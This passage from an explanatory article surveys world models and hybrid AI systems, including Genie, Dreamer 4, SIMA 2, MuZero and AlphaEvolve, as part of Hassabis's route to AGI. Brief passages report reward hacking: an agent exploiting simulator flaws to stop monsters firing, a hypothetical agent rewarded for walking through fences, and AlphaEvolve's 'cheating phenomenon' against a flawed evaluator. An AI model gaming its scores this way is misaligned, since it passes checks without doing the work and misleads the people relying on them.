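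That ratio is also the same whatever the strength of gravity, so a video of a throw in which gravity was 6 m/s² would pass. The slow glass would also pass, because the free-fall task only checks that the distance fallen grows with the square of the time. A generator could do perfectly on both tasks and still mislead a robot trying to catch something.

The best model's overall score of 58% combines physics with visual consistency, so it isn't the share of the physics that the model got right. Physics makes up 85% of each video's score and visual consistency 15%, but the physics part counts as zero if consistency falls below 80 out of 100. A video with perfect physics would therefore score less than 12 if it flickered enough to fall below that threshold.

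Neither of these 2026 comparisons included a Google model, so they provide no direct evidence about the systems Hassabis had in mind. In May 2026, Google launched Gemini Omni, which generates video from any mix of text, images, audio and video. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* claims that it has a better intuitive understanding of gravity, kinetic energy and fluids, but supports this only with a clip of a marble racing along a track and gives no physics scores. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, described Omni as part of a move "from predicting text to simulating reality", according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*.

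Omni fits Hassabis's plan to bring everything together in one model, as it combines video generation with Gemini's ability to reason. This will make it harder to tell where its physics comes from. If Omni draws a correct arc for a ball, it may have learned the arc from footage, or it may be using what Gemini learned from text about projectiles. The difference matters when judging the claim that a system can learn physics just by watching.

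### Outside the training range

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what footage their models were trained on, so a model might predict correctly only because its training data included something similar. Bingyi Kang, Yang Yue and colleagues avoided this problem in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024) by training their own diffusion models on simple simulated videos of coloured shapes moving at a steady speed, colliding, or flying in an arc.

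The models predicted the motion almost perfectly when the speeds and sizes were within the range they had seen in training. Outside that range they failed, and neither more data nor a larger network solved the problem. A ball moving at constant speed v travels a distance vt in time t, so a network that had learned this rule would also have predicted the motion of a faster ball. These networks seemed instead to imitate the closest example from their training. They also relied more on colour than on shape. If all the squares in training had been one colour and all the balls another, a ball in the squares' colour could turn into a square.

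Motamed and colleagues cite the same study for a more encouraging finding, that video models can learn particular physical laws given enough data. The two findings are compatible, because a network can follow a law closely over the range it was trained on without learning anything that applies beyond it. The networks in this study were small by later standards and were trained only on simple shapes, so their failures are weak evidence about Omni.

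A model trained on a large share of the world's video covers a much wider range of situations, and a household robot might seldom encounter anything outside that range. This would help with the robots in Hassabis's argument, but less with his hope of testing scientific hypotheses by simulation, since scientists tend to be most interested in cases that nobody has filmed.

### "What if I did this instead?"

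A generator that continued every video correctly could still be a poor guide to action, because a network trained only on footage predicts what people usually do next, not what a particular push would do. Text prompts partly solve this, since a user can ask Veo for one video of a hand pushing a glass hard and another of a hand lifting it, then compare them. But a robot has to choose a specific force, and "hard" is too vague for that. The main argument against learning by observation, according to Motamed and colleagues, is that a network trained only on footage of others can't try something and see what changes, as a child with a toy can, so it has difficulty distinguishing causes from coincidences.

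Suppose the people in the training videos push full mugs hard and empty mugs gently, so that every mug slides 10 cm, and the videos don't show which mugs are full. A network could predict all of these videos correctly by learning that a pushed mug slides 10 cm. It would then predict the same distance when a robot pushes an empty mug hard, but the mug would slide 30 cm and fall off the table. More footage of people pushing mugs the same way would not correct this mistake, but a single experimental push would reveal it.

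Real footage is more varied than this, and includes toddlers, clumsy waiters and people who break things on purpose for an audience. Training on such footage may help a video generator, much as training on random routes helped the taxi network. Hassabis could therefore be right that watching is enough to learn how ordinary objects behave. Motamed and colleagues were optimistic that prediction alone could lead to a much better understanding of physics, but they left open whether models would eventually have to interact with the world.

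A planner also needs to know how likely each outcome is, and a single video shows only one outcome. In the earlier example of a glass pushed twice towards a table's edge, a robot could generate 100 videos and count the falls. The count would be useful only if glasses fell as often in the videos as in reality, which neither Physics-IQ nor the benchmark from Gao and colleagues tests.

In 2025, Hassabis told Fridman that the next stage for Veo might be to make its videos interactive, so that people could step into them and move around. He said this would start to approach what he would call a world model. DeepMind's Genie adds that interaction, and *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced its most recent version in October.

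## How do DeepMind's world models work?

A video generator becomes a world model in the strict sense when each new frame depends on an action. Training data for such a model is scarce because hardly any of the web's enormous amount of footage comes with a record of which button a player pressed or how hard a hand pushed. DeepMind's first Genie avoided this problem by inferring the actions from the footage itself.

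### Inferring the controls

In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained their model on 30,000 hours of videos of platform games, in which a character runs and jumps through a landscape seen from the side. They first compressed the video with a network called a tokenizer, which replaced each four-by-four-pixel patch of a frame with one of 1,024 possible tokens. Each patch takes up 384 bits as raw colour but only 10 as a token, so the model had far less to predict.

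Another network inferred the actions. Its encoder took in the frames so far and the next frame, and summarized the change as one of eight codes. Its decoder then predicted the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. A character standing on a ledge may be about to step left, step right or jump, and the earlier frames look the same in each case. The decoder can predict the right frame only if the code indicates which move the character made. Eight codes are far too few to describe a whole picture, so training pushes the encoder to use them for whatever can't be predicted from the earlier frames. In a platform game, that is mostly what the player did.

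Each code turned out to have much the same effect from scene to scene, although nobody had assigned it a meaning. Bruce and colleagues compare using the codes to learning the buttons on a new controller.

The last and largest network, the dynamics model, predicts the next frame's tokens from the earlier frames and the codes. To play, a user supplies a starting picture, such as a photograph or a sketch, and picks a code. The model generates a frame, which becomes part of the input for the next frame, and the user picks another code.

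The researchers tested whether the codes were meaningful outside these videos. They used the codes to label the actions in recordings of an expert playing CoinRun, a game that was almost certainly not in the training data, and trained an agent to predict the expert's codes. With as few as 200 examples to match codes to real buttons, the agent did as well as one trained on the expert's button presses. A smaller model, trained on videos of robots without the robots' commands, learned codes for moving the arm up, down and left.

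This is good evidence that a network can learn about actions by watching, as Hassabis hopes. But the codes capture any change that can't be predicted from the past, whoever caused it. On a busy street, a code could come to represent a bus pulling out. An agent that planned with such a model would treat the bus's movement as something it could control.

The first Genie was also slow, generating about one frame per second. Its memory was limited to the last 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds at the frame rate of its training videos.

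### Genie 3 and Genie 4

Genie 3 was DeepMind's first world model that users could explore in real time. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced that it generated a scene from a text description at 24 frames per second. Its visual memory reached back as far as a minute, so if a user looked away from a group of trees and then back, the same trees would usually still be there.

| | Genie (2024) | Genie 3 (2025) | Genie 4 (2026) |
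|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 160 × 90 in training | 720p | not stated |
| Frames per second | about 1 | 24 | not stated |
| Visual memory | 16 frames | up to a minute | not stated |
| Continuous interaction | not stated | a few minutes | around a minute |
| Controls | eight inferred actions | navigation and text | navigation, camera and text |
| Sound | no | no | yes |

Some other methods keep a scene consistent by storing an explicit three-dimensional model of it. Genie 3 has no such model, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter say its consistency emerged from training but don't explain how. Their announcement doesn't give the network's size, design or training data, and neither does the announcement of Genie 4. The account of tokens and inferred actions above is therefore reliable only for the 2024 system. DeepMind does say that Genie 3 still generates its worlds frame by frame, using what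 it has already generated and the user's latest input.

Genie 3 also introduced what DeepMind calls promptable world events, which let a user type an instruction to make it rain or add a character while the scene is running. These events make the simulator more versatile, but they differ from actions. A user might type "the glass falls off the table" and watch it fall without learning whether a particular push would have knocked it off.

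DeepMind acknowledges several limits of Genie 3. An agent can directly perform only a narrow range of actions, and events triggered by text prompts are not necessarily carried out by the agent itself. Genie 3 also has difficulty modeling interactions between several independent agents, can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, often garbles writing unless the user's description includes the words, and runs for minutes, not hours.

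In its announcement of Genie 4, DeepMind repeats most of those limitations and adds that the sound can be inaccurate and that objects can drift or change, especially in long sessions. It no longer lists the limit on actions, although users in the demonstrations still navigate with a keyboard and mouse and use text for most other changes.

It isn't clear whether Genie 4 can keep a world going longer than Genie 3 can. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. DeepMind gives a figure of around a minute of continuous interaction, less than the few minutes it claimed for Genie 3. These figures may measure different things. Anyone with an eligible subscription can try Genie 4 in Project Genie, Google's service for creating and exploring these worlds.

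The more important change is Gemini's role. DeepMind says that Gemini Omni, the video generator described earlier, ties the simulation to how real things look and behave, while other Gemini models supply the reasoning that keeps it coherent. According to Gangwar, Gemini 3.8 Flash handles a complicated request by breaking it into steps, monitoring the scene as Genie generates it, and revising the steps if the user interferes.

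DeepMind advertises the result as "plausible cause-and-effect sequences". In January, Hassabis wanted world models because existing systems, including Gemini, had a poor grasp of causes. Nine months later, DeepMind was using Gemini to help its world model with cause and effect. That fits his expectation that the two kinds of model would converge, but it makes it harder to argue that an understanding of causes has to come from the world model.

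### Practising in a learned game

Parker-Holder and Fruchter call world models a stepping stone to AGI because the models provide an unlimited supply of environments for training agents. Hassabis gave Kantrowitz a different reason, that a robot could use a world model to imagine many trajectories while deciding what to do. An agent trained in a simulator can act without it afterwards, but one that plans this way needs its world model for every decision.

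The clearest example of training in a world model is Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Its task was to find diamonds in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools in a randomly generated world. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a stone pickaxe, and so on back to chopping wood. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find one, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

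An earlier version of Dreamer had already found diamonds in Minecraft by playing the real game. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every agent succeeded within 100 million steps, which is about 58 days of play at Minecraft's 20 steps per second. That much practice would be impractical for a household robot handling real glasses, so Hafner and colleagues allowed Dreamer 4 no practice in the real game. It had only 2,541 hours of recorded human play to learn from, including the players' actions.

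In the first of three training stages, Dreamer 4 learned to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the player's action. In the second, the same network learned to predict what players would do when pursuing a given task, and whether they would earn a reward for completing it.

In the final stage, the agent practised in the model's predictions. Each rollout starts from a moment in the recordings. The policy, the part of the agent that chooses actions, picks one, the world model predicts what follows, and the policy picks again. The agent also learns to estimate the total reward still to come from any point:

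r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ = 0.997

If the estimate at some moment is 0.4, training makes the chosen action more likely when the imagined rollout turns out to be worth 0.6, and less likely when it turns out to be worth 0.1. Another term keeps the policy from moving too far from how people play.

An agent rewarded for success in a simulator may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber's agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing. They made the simulator more random, which made its flaws harder to exploit.

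Hafner and colleagues took care not to build an overly optimistic simulator. Half of the training clips showed players completing tasks, and a model that learned the game from those clips would predict that most attempts succeed. So they trained the predictions on a random sample of play and used the successful clips to train the policy. They also prevented the predictions from depending on the task, so that the simulator wouldn't produce a diamond just because the task was to get one.

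They then tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games:

| Agent | Result |
|---|---|
| VPT, OpenAI's earlier agent | sticks in 53% of games |
| Agent built on Google's Gemma 3 | iron pickaxe in 11% |
| Dreamer 4 | iron pickaxe in 29%, diamond in 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 found seven diamonds in 1,000 games, which is poor by human standards. But it was the first agent to find any without playing the real game during training, and it used about a hundredth as much data as VPT.

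The comparison with Gemma 3, a model trained on text and images, is relevant to Hassabis's argument. When both systems only imitated players, the network that had learned to predict Minecraft video still did better than the one based on Gemma. It had apparently learned things from predicting video that helped it act. But it was trained only on Minecraft, so the result doesn't show that training on video is generally better than training on language.

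In another experiment, the researchers tested whether watching is enough by training the world model on all 2,541 hours of video but including the players' actions for only some of them. With 100 hours of actions, the model's predictions reached 85% on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another, where 0% is the result for a model trained with no actions and 100% the result for one trained with all of them. When the actions came only from the game's ordinary landscapes, the model also learned to predict the effects of actions in two very different-looking regions that it had seen only in videos without actions, reaching 76% and 80%. At least in Minecraft, a system can learn most of what it needs from video without actions, as long as a small share of its training video includes them.

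People could also play inside Dreamer 4's simulation of Minecraft, where a player completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the larger version of a rival model called Oasis. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures that nobody had built. It seems to have predicted what people who place blocks usually build rather than the effects of this player's actions.

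Hafner and colleagues couldn't run the same test on Genie 3, because it accepted only camera movements and a general "interact" button. They see a trade-off between models like Genie, which cover a huge variety of scenes but are imprecise about how objects interact, and earlier Dreamers, which were accurate in narrow settings. Dreamer 4 falls between the two, but a model with Genie's range and Dreamer's precision would be much closer to what Hassabis described.

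### Who planned the route to the diamond?

Despite its length, Dreamer 4's 24,000-action task does not involve the long-term planning that Hassabis said was missing, because the agent heavily discounts distant rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.997, a reward one minute away counts for 0.997¹²⁰⁰, or 2.7%, of its full value. A diamond 20 minutes away counts for practically nothing, about 5 × 10⁻³², so it gave the agent no incentive to chop wood.

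The researchers gave the agent a fixed sequence of tasks that led to a diamond, such as chopping wood, and it pursued them one at a time. It had learned how to make a pickaxe, but people had worked out that it would need one.

The finished agent acts on habits it learned in the world model's simulations, rather than planning by comparing the predicted consequences of different actions. This makes it quick, and may be sensible when simulating the alternatives takes a lot of computation. Dreamer 4's world model generates 21 frames per second on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. That is barely faster than the game runs, and far too slow for a robot that has to compare 100 movements before it acts.

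### An agent inside Genie's worlds

DeepMind's SIMA 2 approaches the same problem by starting with a language model. It is a small Gemini model trained to play 3D video games (SIMA Team, *SIMA 2*, 2025). It receives the same on-screen view as a human player and writes its next actions as text, which software converts into key presses and mouse movements. It can also write out its reasoning. For example, when told to go to the house the colour of a ripe tomato, it inferred that it should look for a red one.

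Without further training, Gemini rarely succeeded at the team's tasks in the training games. The original small model succeeded 3.2% of the time and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%, even after the team worked hard to find good prompts. SIMA 2 came close to human performance. The SIMA Team concludes that skill at acting in such worlds doesn't emerge from training on text, images and video alone, which supports Hassabis's view of the models of the time. But the team built SIMA 2 by training a Gemini model on gameplay, and the agent had no separate world model.

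The training lowered SIMA 2's scores relative to the original model by 8% on a coding test, 15% in mathematics and 20% on difficult science questions. The SIMA Team calls these reductions modest, but the drop in science seems quite large. It suggests that merging everything into one model, as Hassabis plans, may weaken some skills. A larger model might be able to keep both sets of skills.

The team then placed SIMA 2 in realistic landscapes and city streets generated by Genie 3. Genie received the agent's key presses but not its goal, so it could not just show the agent succeeding. SIMA 2 had trained only in games and research environments, yet it could find its way to particular landmarks. The researchers judged this by looking at examples and gave no success rate. Walking to a landmark also does little to test how well Genie simulates physics.

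SIMA 2 can also learn from its own attempts. One Gemini model proposes a task that seems achievable in the scene. SIMA 2 tries it, and another Gemini model scores a recording of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 counts as success. The team trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeats the process.

They tested this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never played. On a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire, its scores rose each round until they passed 50 across the whole set. It sometimes beat the human recordings. This is a step towards the continual learning on Hassabis's list, although SIMA 2 improves in separate rounds of training rather than as it plays.

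The SIMA Team ran the same process in Genie 3's worlds. If it works well there, an agent could keep learning in new places indefinitely without anyone building games or writing tasks. But a game like ASKA has fixed rules that determine whether a berry ends up in the player's bag. In a generated world, one neural network produces what happens and another evaluates whether it counts as success. If the agent can walk through a fence in Genie's world and Gemini rewards it for arriving quickly, the agent will learn to walk through fences.

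For longer tasks, the team used the larger Gemini Pro to direct SIMA 2. Gemini Pro periodically reviewed the recent video, gave SIMA 2 its next instruction and saved a summary as memory. The two models followed a diagram showing how to build a campfire, from collecting wood and stone to placing the finished fire. This is planning on two timescales, as Hassabis wanted, with the language model handling the slower one.

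### Testing robots in generated video

A simulator is useful to a robot's developers only if the robot's success in it predicts success in reality. DeepMind tested this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025), for which it adapted Veo 2, an older version of Google's video generator, to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras would see.

DeepMind trained its video model Veo further on recordings of robots, so that it could generate video from a picture of the scene and a series of exact positions for the robot's arms. These positions are more precise than an instruction to push something "hard". The model produced matching views from four cameras, because a single camera can easily miss what a gripper is doing.

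The researchers compared eight versions of the software that controls the robot. Each version attempted five kinds of task, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People watched the generated eight-second videos and marked each attempt as a success or failure. The researchers checked the predictions in this and later tests against more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

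The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately. Its predicted success rates were all lower than the real ones but rose roughly in line with them.

To measure ranking errors, the researchers compared each version with those the simulator had ranked on the wrong side of it, and took the largest difference in real success rate. They then averaged these differences across all versions, so a perfect ranking scores 0. Suppose three versions really succeed 70%, 60% and 30% of the time, and the simulator predicts 40%, 45% and 10%. It has swapped the best two, whose real success rates differ by 0.10, and placed the third correctly. The average is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3, or about 0.07.

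That imaginary simulator would help someone choose among the three versions, because even its mistake makes a difference of only 10 points. But it would be no use for finding out whether a robot breaks one glass in ten or one in a hundred.

The Gemini Robotics Team also tested conditions that the robots had not trained for. They used an image generator to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to a picture of a scene, ran the simulation, and then set up the same scene in the laboratory. For the best version of the software, the simulator correctly predicted that nearby toys would reduce performance least, a new background more, and handling an unfamiliar object most. The ranking error was 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. All the versions did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made the versions harder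 to tell apart.

The videos sometimes revealed why a robot failed. Asked to put a pink brush in a bowl, one robot reached for a more familiar object, a banana, instead. The team also generated scenes containing hazards and looked for dangerous behaviour, such as mishandling a knife, which is much safer than looking for it with a real robot. They reproduced some of what they found on real robots.

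These results are the best evidence that DeepMind's video models predict the effects of actions rather than just producing convincing videos. But the tests are less demanding than they might appear, because a success rate averages over many attempts, and mistakes in individual videos can cancel out. A robot planning its next movement needs to predict correctly what will happen to the particular glass in front of it.

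DeepMind also describes an early robotics experiment with Genie 4 that is harder to interpret. Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a robot, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. A caption that describes the robot lifting a glass makes Genie likely to show the glass being lifted, so the video illustrates the plan but does little to test it.

Such simulators are useful for driving because the events that matter most are rare and dangerous. In February 2026 Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, introduced the Waymo World Model, which it built on Genie 3. The model generates camera images and matching lidar readings, the distance measurements Waymo's cars make with laser pulses. Engineers can change the weather or traffic, simulate an encounter with a tornado or an elephant, and replay a real incident with the car driving differently.

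Replaying an incident comes closest to what a planner needs, because it shows what would have happened after a different action. But the replay depends on predicting how other drivers would have responded. The sample clips Waymo released with the system can't establish how those drivers, or a real elephant, would react to a driverless taxi.

### How small errors add up

Every system in this section feeds its predictions back in as inputs, so a mistake in one frame affects all the later ones. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say this makes an interactive world harder to generate than a finished video of the same length.

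Suppose a model makes a new error of 1 mm at each step when predicting an object's position, always in the same direction. The total error then follows

new error = a × old error + 1 mm

where a depends on the situation. For a marble settling in a bowl, a is below 1, because the marble ends up at the bottom wherever it started. For a glass pushed along a table, a is about 1. For a ball rolling along a ridge, a is above 1, since a ball slightly to one side soon moves further to that side.

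| Steps | a = 0.9 (marble in a bowl) | a = 1 (glass on a table) | a = 1.1 (ball on a ridge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 mm | 10 mm | 16 mm |
| 30 | 10 mm | 30 mm | 164 mm |
| 60 | 10 mm | 60 mm | 3,035 mm |

The same model stays accurate about the marble indefinitely, but its prediction for the ball is off by three metres. A better model doesn't help much on the ridge, because halving the error made at each step would delay an equally bad prediction by only about seven steps.

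Like language models, these networks learn from real data but continue from their own output when they are used. The frames they generate contain small flaws that no camera would produce. Because the networks did not encounter such flaws in training, they make larger mistakes, and those mistakes make the next input even less familiar.

Hafner and colleagues reduced the build-up of errors in long generated videos in two ways. They trained Dreamer 4 to predict the clean frame instead of the direction from noise to frame, because small errors in the direction accumulated over time. They also added a little noise to the past frames during generation, so that the model would rely less on fine details that might be wrong. The picture then stayed sharp in generated videos of any length.

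A world model can generate a sharp picture that is still a wrong prediction. Dreamer 4 generates each frame from only the previous 9.6 seconds, so if a player leaves a chest behind for longer than that, the model has no record of it when the player returns and may show something else in its place.

A robot can often avoid the problem by replanning, as in the earlier example of the glass. If it takes a new picture every half second, its errors never have time to grow. A model that is reliable for a few seconds may be enough for clearing tables.

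Hassabis's student can't choose a degree by predicting the next ten years frame by frame. At 24 frames per second, ten years is about 7.6 billion frames, and no improvement in accuracy will make a rollout of that length trustworthy. The model would have to take much larger steps, such as a year at a time. Errors have fewer chances to grow over ten steps, but each step is harder to predict. If a model had a 90% chance of being right about each year, independently of the others, it would be right about all ten only 35% of the time.

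A model that predicts careers a year at a time would also need different training data. Video can teach a network how a glass falls, but not why one degree leads to a better job than another. The model would have to learn mainly from statistics and written accounts, which language models already train on.

However, the student doesn't need an accurate forecast of all ten years, because someone who hates chemistry after a year of lectures can switch to law. The forecast has to be good enough for the student to pick a sensible first year and avoid choices that would be hard to reverse.

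## What is Hassabis's hybrid route to AGI?

A Go player faces a small version of the student's problem. The game is too long to predict, but the player still has to pick a sensible first move. DeepMind's program AlphaGo chose its moves by combining a neural network with a search procedure. Hassabis mentioned AlphaGo when Kantrowitz asked him whether a system with many hard-coded parts could count as AGI.

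Hassabis began with "No", then said it depended on how much was hard-coded, because he was "very interested in hybrid systems". His examples were AlphaGo and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. In the same answer he described AlphaEvolve, which combines language models with an evolutionary search. He used the word "converge" for his plan to combine Gemini's language, image and video abilities in one model. A hybrid like AlphaGo keeps a learned network and a hand-written procedure as separate parts, whereas convergence merges several networks into one and doesn't require search.

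In late 2025, Hassabis had explained on DeepMind's podcast how the two might fit together. According to an unofficial transcript by Versolexis, he compared the foundation models of the time to AlphaGo, which started from human knowledge. Those models had absorbed most of what people had put on the internet, but developers were still in the early days of adding "search or thinking on top". He hoped that a system like AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, would later start discovering knowledge for itself.

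### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

A Go player has roughly 250 legal moves each turn, so looking five moves ahead means nearly a trillion sequences. AlphaGo examined only a tiny fraction of them. One neural network, trained on records of human games, suggested moves that a strong player might consider. Another estimated who would win from a given position, so the program didn't have to play every line to the end. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search used both networks to decide which lines to explore. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

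AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, learned without any human games. It played against itself, and DeepMind trained its network to imitate the moves its search selected. This improved the network, which in turn improved the search. After three days of training, it won 100 games to nil against the version that had played Lee Sedol. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi.

These programs still needed people to supply the rules of the game. The programs used the rules to work out the position after each imagined move, list the legal replies and recognise the end of a game. The rules of Go are a perfect world model that fits on a page, but nobody can write a page of rules that perfectly predicts what will happen to a glass on a kitchen table.

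### MuZero's learned model

MuZero removed that requirement. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how the program learns its own model of a game and uses it to search for moves. Hassabis co-wrote the paper, although he didn't mention MuZero to Kantrowitz. MuZero is DeepMind's clearest example of what he says AGI needs, a system that predicts the results of its possible actions and compares them.

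MuZero has three learned functions:

- **Representation:** s = h(observations)
- **Dynamics:** r, s′ = g(s, a)
- **Prediction:** p, v = f(s)

The representation function turns the program's observations, such as the last eight positions on a Go board, into a list of numbers called a hidden state, s. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, a, and returns the next hidden state, s′, and any immediate reward, r, such as points in a video game. The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a probability, p, for each possible action and an estimate, v, of how well the game will turn out.

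To imagine a line of play, MuZero applies h once to the real board and then g once for each imagined move. It checks for illegal moves only in the real position, so the rest of the search could in principle include them. But it soon learns to give these moves almost no probability, because they never occur in the games it trains on.

It learns all three functions together from its own games. The training program picks a position from a past game, applies h, and then applies g five times using the moves the players made. At each step it adjusts the functions so that p comes closer to the search's preferences at that point in the game, v to the final result, and r to the reward received.

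### Choosing a line to explore

A search that always followed the best-looking move would never find out that another was better. One that tried every move equally often would waste most of its time. For each move a, MuZero therefore calculates

Q(a) + P(a) × (√N / (1 + N(a))) × (1.25 + ln((N + 19,653) / 19,652))

and explores the move with the highest total. Q(a) is the average value of the lines explored so far that began with that move, on a scale from 0 to 1. P(a) is the probability that the network gave the move before the search began. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all moves.

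Everything after Q(a) is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. The logarithm has little effect, because even after 800 simulations it raises the 1.25 only to 1.29.

Suppose MuZero has run 100 simulations from a position with three reasonable moves:

| Move | P(a) | Times tried | Average value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.60 | 0.106 | 0.706 |
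| B | 0.3 | 26 | 0.55 | 0.139 | 0.689 |
| C | 0.1 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.251 | 0.751 |

Move C has the lowest average and the network gave it a low rating, but four tries are not much evidence, so the search tries it again. If the new line scores 0.30, C's average falls to 0.46 and its total to 0.670, and the next simulation goes back to A. If the line scores 0.90, C's total rises to 0.790 and the search stays with C.

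In board games, MuZero ran 800 simulations before each move. It then chose a move according to how often the search had tried each option, since the search keeps returning to moves that still look strong after more simulations.

### What the hidden state leaves out

MuZero's hidden state keeps whatever helps the network predict good moves, values and rewards. It can drop the rest, because training doesn't require it to contain enough information to redraw the board. Genie, by contrast, has to generate every leaf on a tree, whether or not the tree matters. Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that planning at the level of pixels would take too much computation in large problems.

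This worked very well for games. In Go, MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero with a smaller network and without being given the rules. Its play kept improving as the researchers raised its thinking time from a tenth of a second to ten seconds, as AlphaZero's did with perfect rules. On 57 Atari games, it set a new record for average performance and beat the best earlier system, which was model-free, on 42.

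Extra search helped MuZero much less on Atari than in Go, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate on Atari. MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to taking the action its network initially favours. Like Dreamer 4, it had learned by the end of training to act well without much planning.

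Learning these models took more practice than a robot could realistically get with real glasses. The record-setting version used 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of play at the console's 60 frames per second. A more data-efficient version still used 200 million frames, or 39 days of play.

The 2019 version also returned only one next state for each action. In the earlier example, where a push usually moves a glass 4 cm but sometimes 8 cm, it could learn how well a push turns out on average. But it couldn't treat the short and long slides as separate branches and plan a different next action for each. Schrittwieser and colleagues left that for future work.

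MuZero learns what matters for one goal, which is a deeper difficulty for Hassabis. A robot trained this way to keep glasses intact might discard their colour, since it doesn't affect that goal, and then be unable to fetch the blue glass when asked. A general agent has to serve goals that nobody thought of during training, so it can't discard as much information. Generating every pixel is wasteful, but it forces a model to keep details such as colour.

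### AlphaEvolve's search for programs

AlphaEvolve searches for computer programs, with a language model suggesting the changes. A user supplies a description of the problem, a simple program to start from, and a scoring program called an evaluator. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
2. Gemini models write altered versions.
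3. The evaluator runs each new program and gives it a score.
4. The higher-scoring programs go into the pool from which later prompts draw.

Older forms of evolutionary search made mostly random changes, and most random changes to a program break it. A language model has been trained on enough code to suggest changes that make sense, although many still fail. AlphaEvolve uses an evaluator to test which ones work, so it doesn't have to predict this in advance.

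Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, ordinarily takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice reduces the 4 × 4 case to 49. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the AlphaEvolve system found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that for number systems in general, the record of 49 had stood for over half a century.

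The saving of one multiplication compounds when a program divides a large matrix into blocks, and those blocks into smaller ones. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices with five levels of division takes 48⁵ multiplications, or about 255 million, which is 10% fewer than the 282 million for 49⁵. A computer won't necessarily finish 10% sooner, because such methods also need many additions. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version that also works for ordinary real numbers, with 204 other operations for each 4 × 4 product, but doesn't claim a measured gain in speed.

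AlphaEvolve reached this result indirectly, by making 15 successive changes to a program that searches for multiplication methods. The improved program found the method that uses 48 multiplications. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains that this approach is efficient because each language model call is slow and computationally intensive, but a single call can produce a search program that tests millions of candidates with little computation.

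In that paper, the mathematician Terence Tao and three coauthors tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. They found it worked best on problems that were within reach of existing mathematics but that nobody had had time to work through. They thought it was probably the wrong tool where progress needed a deep new idea. AlphaEvolve therefore falls short of the kind of invention Hassabis expects from AGI, although some of its constructions led Tao to write two further papers.

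People also contributed more than the word "autonomous" suggests. On one problem, AlphaEvolve kept finding mediocre constructions until the researchers told it that a better one of a certain size existed. It improved immediately and eventually matched that size. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months working out which goals and scores would guide it to valid solutions.

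### The need for a reliable score

Kantrowitz asked Hassabis what would happen if a language model mastered human knowledge and then went beyond it, as AlphaZero had gone beyond human Go. "That would be the AGI moment," Hassabis replied. He expected such a system to discover a room-temperature superconductor or a better battery.

AlphaZero could go beyond human play because the rules determined who had won every game. MuZero's search relies on its own estimates, which may be wrong, but the result of each finished game corrects them. AlphaEvolve's evaluator can similarly test a proposed method by multiplying it out and checking every term, however strange the method looks. Nobody has an equivalent test for superconductors. Somebody has to make each material, cool it and measure its resistance, so scoring a million proposed materials would take a long time.

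A score that is quick to compute but imperfect is risky, because a search through many candidates is good at finding bad ones that score well. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 works, and the evaluator always approves it but also approves one in every 1,000 failures. Out of 10,000 candidates, the evaluator will approve about 11, of which 10 are failures. Although the evaluator is 99.9% accurate, an approved candidate picked at random has only about a 9% chance of working.

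Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit faults like this and called it a "cheating phenomenon". In some problems, a function had to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator checked it only at separate points. A program could then score well with a function that dipped below zero between those points.

A score must also measure how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, the researchers got better results by scoring the distances between cylinders instead of counting the pairs that touched, because even a small improvement then raised the score slightly. A student choosing a degree gets no such feedback, because nobody can report how close the other degrees came, and people disagree about what makes a job better.

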